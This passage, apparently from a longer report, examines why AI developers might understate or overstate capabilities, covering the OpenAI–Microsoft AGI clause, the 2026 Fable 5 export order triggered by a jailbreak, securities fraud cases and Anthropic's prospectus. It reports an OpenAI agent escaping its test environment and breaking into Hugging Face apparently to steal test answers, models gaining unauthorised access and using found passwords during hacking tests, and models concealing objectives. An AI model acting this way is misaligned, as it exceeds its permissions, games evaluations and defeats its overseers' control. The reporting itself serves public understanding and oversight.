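The federal case over whether OpenAI had deviated from its founding mission went to trial in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that on May 18 the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed. The verdict did not resolve any questions about GPT-4. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

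While Musk was suing, OpenAI could not safely call a model AGI and keep licensing it to Microsoft as before, because he could have used the statement to argue that OpenAI was licensing technology it had promised to withhold. This is the clearest way the clause could have pushed OpenAI to understate its models' capabilities in public. The pressure came from an outsider who wanted the clause enforced, while OpenAI and Microsoft both preferred to keep doing business.

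### What the executives said

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and suggested that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. This test fit Microsoft's incentive under the clause, because no model was likely to pass it soon and Microsoft would have kept its rights for a long time. But many people with no stake in the contract also prefer to judge AI by its economic effects, and Nadella may have meant what he said.

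Altman's statements are harder to fit to a single interest. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder reports. That October, on the day of the new agreement with Microsoft, he described AGI as a multi-year process that was already under way. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes him as preferring a more specific goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, to a definition that would satisfy everyone. Someone who found the term useless might talk this way, but so might a negotiator who wanted to keep the account of AGI vague so that he could later either declare or deny that it had been reached.

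Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed. The timing was awkward because the clause was still in force and Musk's case had not yet come to trial. OpenAI did not formally declare AGI after the remark, and Microsoft kept its rights.

Brockman went further when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Asked about AGI, he told reporters "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, 2026). A journalist at the same briefing asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

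Brockman's answer suggests that the contract had made the term "AGI" more delicate to use, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had been holding back until the clause was gone. The claim may also reflect the fact that Astra was a much stronger model, from OpenAI's largest training run to date, and that companies like to present their product launches as historic. Altman had made a similar claim while the clause still applied. If OpenAI did believe earlier that it had AGI, the payments it could have stopped gave it a reason to say so sooner.

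### The Charter's promise and Amazon's $35 billion

OpenAI's Charter also commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to keep competing would therefore have a reason to understate the rival's capabilities, overstate OpenAI's or question the rival's commitment to safety.

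The pressure is probably slight, because the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and a rival would struggle to enforce it. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, nobody else can get there first, and the promise, read literally, no longer applies.

Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) relayed a report by The Information that $35 billion of the money would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating. If they kept this term, OpenAI could have received the money sooner by declaring AGI, which would have added to the ordinary temptation to exaggerate when raising funds.

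The published contract does not show whether there is an AGI condition. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) states that the company must buy the remaining shares if OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or goes public, and may buy them earlier. Amazon redacted the definition of the milestone in the attached agreement. GeekWire notes that the link to AGI was speculation, and quotes Altman on the day of the deal: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark rules out an arrangement like Microsoft's, in which a partner's rights end at AGI, but it does not rule out a payment that falls due when OpenAI reaches AGI.

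Amazon had paid the whole $35 billion by July 31, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, although OpenAI had not gone public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June 30, and did not explain why. GeekWire reports that the secret milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. Amazon therefore probably chose to make the first payment, unless those five days spanned the end of June. The second payment could have been voluntary too, and neither shows that OpenAI told Amazon it had reached AGI.

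## Political and public costs of appearing powerful

Under an AGI clause, a company can lose only what it agreed to put at risk, but governments, courts and voters can impose burdens beyond that, and they may be quicker to do so when a developer looks powerful. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have studied companies' similar fear of looking too profitable.

### Companies that preferred lower profits

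Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, asked why managers support or oppose new accounting rules. One motive in their model is to avoid *political costs*, the losses a company expects from hostile action by governments or the public because it looks powerful or profitable. High reported profits can attract new taxes or regulation, and large companies are the most visible targets. Watts and Zimmerman therefore predicted that a large company will support a rule that lowers its reported profit. They found that this prediction, known as the *political cost hypothesis*, fitted the letters companies had sent to the US accounting standards board about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation.

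Size is a crude measure of political danger, because large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. Later researchers studied cases where officials were about to make a decision based on a company's profits. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied 23 American companies in five industries that would benefit from import protection. The US International Trade Commission had to decide whether imports had injured each industry, and low profits helped the industry's case.

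Jones looked at *accruals*, the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid, such as depreciation and allowances for customers who may never pay. Managers have to estimate many of these, so they can lower profits without changing anything about the business. To separate ordinary accruals from suspicious ones, Jones used data from each company's earlier years to estimate

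T/A = a × (1/A) + b × (R/A) + c × (P/A) + e,

where T is total accruals, A the company's assets at the start of the year, R the change in revenue, and P the value of its property, plant and equipment. The remainder, e, is the part that the company's circumstances do not explain. If the formula predicts accruals of −$40 million for a steelmaker with $1 billion in assets, and it reports −$55 million, the unexplained part is −$15 million, or 1.5% of assets. Jones found that the unexplained accruals lowered profits during the investigations.

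Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found the same pattern among EU companies that had asked for tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The effect was stronger when the accounts directly affected the size of the tariff. Welker discussed the preliminary findings in an interview with QSB Insight, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, and put the unexplained part at about +1% of assets in the baseline years and −1% in the years of supposed injury. At that rate, a company with €500 million in assets and a steady profit of €30 million would report €35 million in the baseline years and €25 million in the injury years.

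*The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* (Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, 2017) shows that models of this type do not control properly for growth when applied to quarterly accounts. Jones used annual accounts, but a related problem could arise there, because companies that ask for protection are often shrinking, which can change their accruals without any manipulation. The European study partly addresses this concern. Welker said that when officials later reviewed whether the tariffs were helping, companies' unexplained accruals raised their profits instead. Shrinkage would not easily explain why the direction changed with the incentive.

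AI developers have similar room for judgement when they decide how hard to test a model or how to describe an ambiguous result. But two of the European findings suggest limits to how far they would use it to look weak. Companies that were raising money lowered their reported profits less, and the leading AI developers raise money almost constantly. The effect also weakened as more companies joined a complaint, which Godsell and colleagues interpret as free-riding. A developer that plays down its own model to calm hostility towards the whole industry would likewise suffer all the harm of looking weak, while its rivals shared the benefit. It has more reason to look weak when officials might single it out.

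### How Anthropic lost its two newest models for 18 days

In June 2026 the US government singled out Anthropic. The company had warned about the hacking ability of its Mythos models and kept an earlier one from wide release. On June 9 it launched Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which it advertised as more capable than any model it had made generally available.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. Goldman described how researchers were also angry about the restrictions that Anthropic had at first hidden from Fable 5's users.

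Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a press report quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). A US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

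The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get approval before giving access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

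Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld, whose news agency saw the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, though the company understood that the concern was a jailbreak. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a letter can name a general danger without explaining why officials think it has arisen. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had recently left his post as White House head of AI policy, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

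Anthropic objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Senator Mark Warner told the news site CyberScoop that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards.

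A commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *American government takes down Claude Fable* thought Anthropic's defence missed the point, because a trick that gets past a safeguard on an easy problem might also work on a hard one that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic's answer in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a trick that got through the margin might still fail on dangerous requests. The company's tests found that nothing Amazon had obtained required an ability unique to Mythos. Several weaker models identified the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the same exploit. These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the technique further.

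On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic also promised to tell the government more about its models than before, through earlier access to the most advanced ones and advance copies of its reports on misuse, and to provide computing for official tests.

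### The boast or the broken safeguard?

If the government acted because Anthropic had called its models dangerous, other developers have a reason to say less about the dangers of their own. If it acted because a safeguard had failed, they have a reason to build better safeguards, or perhaps to keep quiet about failures. Comparing the models available that week helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

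| Model | Claimed hacking ability | Safeguards | In the June 12 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Very high in the underlying model | Public release; Amazon reported a jailbreak | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Very high | Fewer safeguards, vetted partners only | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Very high | Vetted partners only | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lower | Found the same flaws as Fable 5 | No |

Claiming high capability was not enough to trigger an order. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker, and the government did not restrict that model. The jailbreak explains the timing, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had dealt with it. Anthropic was still making strong claims on the day the controls ended, when it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit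 software vulnerabilities better than any other model.

Anthropic's reputation for dangerous models is the most likely reason officials treated the jailbreak, a small failure, as a serious one. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, and nobody ordered Anthropic to withdraw it. Sacks wrote that a failure of Fable 5's safeguards would expose Mythos, and that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon". The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding concerned safeguards on Fable 5.

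Politics may also have contributed. Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). The commentators at Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought Anthropic kept making itself an enemy of the White House for no reason. If hostility to Anthropic was the deciding factor, a developer on better terms with the administration could make the same claims at less risk.

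Some people predicted that other developers would disclose less about their models' capabilities. A second commenter under Mowshowitz's post called the order an incentive to "underreport capabilities" or, worse, to test too little, because "you won't find what you don't look for". Another expected rival companies to hide what their models could do. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had invited scrutiny by publicizing Mythos's abilities so loudly. Mowshowitz described people who thought the company should have lied or said nothing, a view he rejected. These are outsiders' predictions and opinions, and none includes an example of a developer that changed a report because of the order.

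Understating a model's ability works badly when a partner can test it. Even if Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a bland announcement, Amazon's researchers could still have found the jailbreak and told the government. A developer that wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience would do better to limit what partners can test, but Anthropic instead invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

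### The June 2 executive order

The government had just created a gentler procedure for such models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Faegre Drinker's summary, told officials to set up a classified process for identifying *covered frontier models*, advanced AI models that raise cybersecurity concerns. Their developers may give the government access before release and help choose the trusted partners who get them early. The order also called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities.

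Developers can decline to take part, so the label by itself burdens them little and gives them less reason to look weak than the EU's systemic-risk class does. The directive to Anthropic gave them more reason, because it showed that officials who regard a model as dangerous can also restrict it through export controls, even if its developer has cooperated. A person close to Anthropic, quoted by Freifeld, said the company had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 and had received approval to release it.

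Because the process is classified, a company could play down its model's capabilities to officials while promoting the model to customers. But early access would let officials run their own tests, so a developer that wanted to mislead them would do better to decline the invitation, though declining after June 12 might look suspicious.

### Warnings and test records in court

A company's statements about its models can also support legal claims against it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent that used two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman about it. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they quote OpenAI's description of the unreleased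 model as "even more capable" and argue that the company's products may pose an imminent risk to their states' citizens.

The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of tests in which it had prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and any staff recommendations for stronger safeguards. A lawyer who read that list might advise a developer to run fewer such tests and write less down. The letter also asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. If OpenAI had agreed, it would have known less about its models' most dangerous abilities and had less to report in later system cards.

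That request was a reaction to a real break-in, so it is poor evidence that officials punish candour. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible, so describing the model modestly would not have kept the incident secret. The attorneys general also demanded protection for whistleblowers, which makes later concealment harder. OpenAI did not become noticeably more guarded, and in the same month it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

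On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may lead executives to give fewer such warnings, even if it fails.

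Developers also take a legal risk if they stop warning the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of deceptive practices and of disregarding safety warnings when it launched ChatGPT, according to Faegre Drinker. A developer that stopped giving warnings because of the November suit would make a complaint like Florida's easier to bring. Careful lawyers would probably recommend precise warnings and fewer remarks about the end of humanity. That might change the tone of public statements without making models seem weaker than they are.

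### Research on lost jobs

A model that can do people's work impresses customers but worries the people who do that work. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues about a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

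OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on how people use AI and on its effects, including where it might cause disruption. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was releasing the technology. Kwon may have meant this sincerely, but it would also be a convenient reason not to publish a worrying study. Outsiders cannot judge, because nobody has released a suppressed paper.

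If the report is right, OpenAI withheld information about AI's effects, which is different from understating what its models can do. It published evidence of their abilities in September 2025, when it released GDPval, a test based on real tasks from 44 occupations, and reported that the best models were approaching the quality of experienced professionals. Readers could draw pessimistic conclusions about jobs from that result alone.

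Other executives have drawn those conclusions in public. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. A month later, Jassy told Amazon's staff that he expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. These executives should be among those who most fear a backlash over jobs, which suggests that such fear doesn't strongly discourage public predictions. The pressure seems to affect detailed research more, perhaps because a prediction can serve as a call for action or an advertisement, while a study of workers who have already lost their jobs mostly looks like an accusation.

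### Data centres without a name

Residents near a proposed data centre worry about electricity bills, water and pollution, but rarely about how much compute goes into a model. Some of them can vote on data centres. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

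Companies often keep local plans vague by having officials sign confidentiality agreements. In Arizona, officials who had signed such agreements spent months discussing a data centre complex near Tucson known only as Project Blue. In July 2025 the local news site Arizona Luminaria used public records to identify Amazon's cloud business as the intended user, and Tucson's city council unanimously rejected the project the next month. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court to keep the newspaper *The Oregonian* from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up in December 2022, and the records showed that the data centres used more than a quarter of its water supply.

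This secrecy can also hide computing capacity. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. At typical speeds, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days. A company that hides a site's power use from its neighbours therefore also deprives researchers of one of their better clues about its compute, even if it didn't intend to.

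A company that keeps its name or a site's power needs confidential is withholding information. It is understating if it tells residents that the site will need 100 megawatts while planning for 300. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since landowners may raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is Amazon or Google. But large sites are hard to conceal for long, and Project Blue suggests that secrecy can make opposition worse, because residents who discover a hidden owner have one more reason to distrust the project.

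### Did developers become quieter after June?

The main objection to this argument is that the leading developers keep announcing alarming abilities. If they were very worried about political consequences, Anthropic should have toned down its claims after losing its two best models for 18 days. Instead it told investors in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's president said in September that he thought the company had reached AGI, and in December both companies announced their models' cryptographic findings.

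There are some signs that companies are changing how they present ability. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 around the time the controls on Fable 5 ended. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* quotes a reader's comment that reproduces part of the announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that the model had a "much lower ability to perform cybersecurity tasks" than its current Opus models. This came directly after praise for the model's safer behaviour, and the commenter could not tell whether Anthropic meant the low ability as a virtue. A year earlier, a developer would hardly have expected weakness at a technical skill to reassure anyone. The statement may well be accurate, since Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models and Anthropic cited evaluations for it.

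Governments now seem to receive more of the detail before the public does. Anthropic promised this in June, and both companies consulted the US government before the December announcement. Security alone could explain this, but a company that feared another order like Lutnick's would also have reason to tell officials first, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

A comparison of announcements before and after June is also limited to the abilities that companies chose to announce. Models improved quickly over those months, so developers might have had far more to report in November than in May and still have reported a smaller share of it. The continued announcements show that OpenAI and Anthropic did not generally stop disclosing abilities. They are much weaker evidence about smaller developers, whose tests attract little attention and who could leave out an alarming result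 without anyone expecting to see it.

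## Pressures to overclaim, and which pressure wins where

OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong financial reason to keep announcing impressive abilities through 2026, because both were preparing to go public. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), three American companies could go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. A company that sells 5% of itself at $1 trillion raises $50 billion. If a more flattering account of its models makes investors value it 1% higher, the same stake raises another $500 million. The company in the earlier example saved only €10 million by hiding its compute from a regulator.

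### What a high figure buys

Investors care about total computing capacity because a developer without enough chips has to turn customers away. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract and how much was under construction. A company can announce capacity years before it exists. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, replied that they didn't have the money. By September the partners had announced sites worth more than $400 billion, most of them still unbuilt. The January announcement also gave President Trump a huge investment to celebrate in his first week, which probably helped OpenAI's standing with the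 new government.

Computing capacity also attracts staff. When Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta's new AI laboratory in July 2025, he promised researchers more compute per person than any competitor offered. He said that candidates had once asked how many people they would manage, but now wanted few people and many chips.

Customers reward high test scores, and a developer can raise its score by entering a special version of its model. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and said so in the announcement. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena's organisers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

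Research results can attract investors and recruits. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on 11 others. The claim was false, because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked problems as open if he personally knew of no solution. He called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful work, and later models did solve Erdős problems that were really open.

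The correction took about a day. Bloom could easily check the claim, and rivals were happy to draw attention to it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. A developer that plays down its model takes no customers from its rivals, so they have less reason to expose it, and outsiders often can't test the ability in question. Known overclaims would therefore outnumber known understatements even if developers made both equally often.

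### What securities law punishes

American companies that lie to investors about their technology can face a civil case from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, and a criminal one from prosecutors. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the SEC has applied its ordinary fraud rules to AI. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, if the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about it. Under Section 17(a)(2), a company that raises money with a false or misleading statement can be liable even if it was only careless.

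Kubient sold software called KAI that supposedly used AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. When the company went public, it told investors that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, KAI had analysed no actual data. The chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

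Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said could complete purchases without human intervention. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still undecided. Prosecutors also say he restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told people the data were a trade secret. AI developers give a similar reason for withholding their training compute, and it may well be true in their case. But if the allegations are right, a company can use secrecy to hide weakness as well as strength, depending on its audience.

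Penalties can be small compared with the money raised. The founder of GenesisAI, a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. The SEC alleged in its complaint that the company's revenue projections of up to $250 million had no reasonable basis and that its customer waitlist did not exist. In the settlement described in SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of the money raised, without admitting anything. The threat of prison in cases like Kubient's is probably a better deterrent than such a small penalty.

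All these companies were selling products that barely worked or didn't work at all. None of the AI cases in Quinn Emanuel's survey concerns a leading developer that exaggerated what a real, powerful model could do. The firm advises companies to be especially careful with "concrete, verifiable metrics", since it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a general impression is misleading. Courts often dismiss vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. An executive who exaggerates therefore takes less legal risk by claiming that AGI has arrived than by inventing a benchmark score.

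The same rules apply when a company understates. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied that it was discussing a merger, and shareholders who had sold at a lower price before the merger sued. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such denials can mislead sellers and made it easier for them to sue as a group. A listed AI developer that falsely called its new model mediocre could face a similar claim from investors who sold their shares, though saying nothing would be less risky.

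### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic said in its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. On that reading, Anthropic is making a very bold claim about capability to investors.

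Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page S-1. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. As a result, Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.

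A long list of risks is weak evidence that a company is worried, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not seen as a threat to humanity, had 50,400. Specific admissions are better evidence of a company's candour. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information.

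Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly presented alignment as an ordinary technical problem. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and few investors would guess such a number from a warning that AI "could" be catastrophic. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated how much money it would give up for safety. Investors have reason to dislike both high odds of catastrophe and forgone money. The company had an incentive to make its models sound powerful and their dangers manageable, while its lawyers had an incentive to list every danger they could think of.

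### Are the danger warnings advertising?

Calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound very capable. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Four months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated international slowdown or pause while it was preparing its share sale, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Critics quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) saw such warnings as fear-mongering or a calculated attempt to win over investors.

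Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". *Regulatory capture* means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification system would require, while start-ups do not. The leading American companies would also benefit from stricter treatment of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that these companies' warnings have come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead.

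Amodei responds, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or repair its safeguards after releasing it. This is true whether or not Anthropic benefits from the argument. Anthropic's behaviour towards the government also doesn't fit a capture strategy well. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* argues that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. By 2026 the conflict had hurt Anthropic badly. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

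OpenAI is easier to suspect because its argument changed. In 2025 it lobbied against California's SB 53 and told Governor Gavin Newsom that young companies often could not absorb the costs that large ones could. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the same law by requiring monitoring of models during development and tougher cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought they might be necessary. For now the rules would give those developers little protection, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI also had a good reason to change its mind about monitoring, since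 its models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Developers' warnings about their models have sometimes been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, and critics still cite the episode. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, which suggests a sincere mistake, although it set up a for-profit arm to raise money in March 2019.

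The dispute over motives cannot show whether a particular warning is true, because a company may profit from an accurate warning or believe a mistaken one. The only way to find out whether a company has overclaimed is to compare what it said with what the model can do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a "leap" in the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair their software first.

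The restriction also kept most sceptics from checking. One sceptic, quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The podcaster Rob Wiblin published an alarmed video about the model, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

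The UK government's AI Security Institute, which did have access, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. But the journalist Tom Quinn noted that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended systems.

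Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) is the most thorough outside review of the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's competing model, was about three months ahead (one to five months).

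Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

Finding flaws was harder to assess, because no public test of it was difficult enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search also rose sharply, which weakens this as evidence for Anthropic's claim. Suppose companies had been spending $1 million a month on an older model that found one serious flaw for every $10,000, or 100 a month. If they raised spending to $3.62 million and further flaws were no harder to find, the same model would have found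 362, an increase as large as the one recorded in May.

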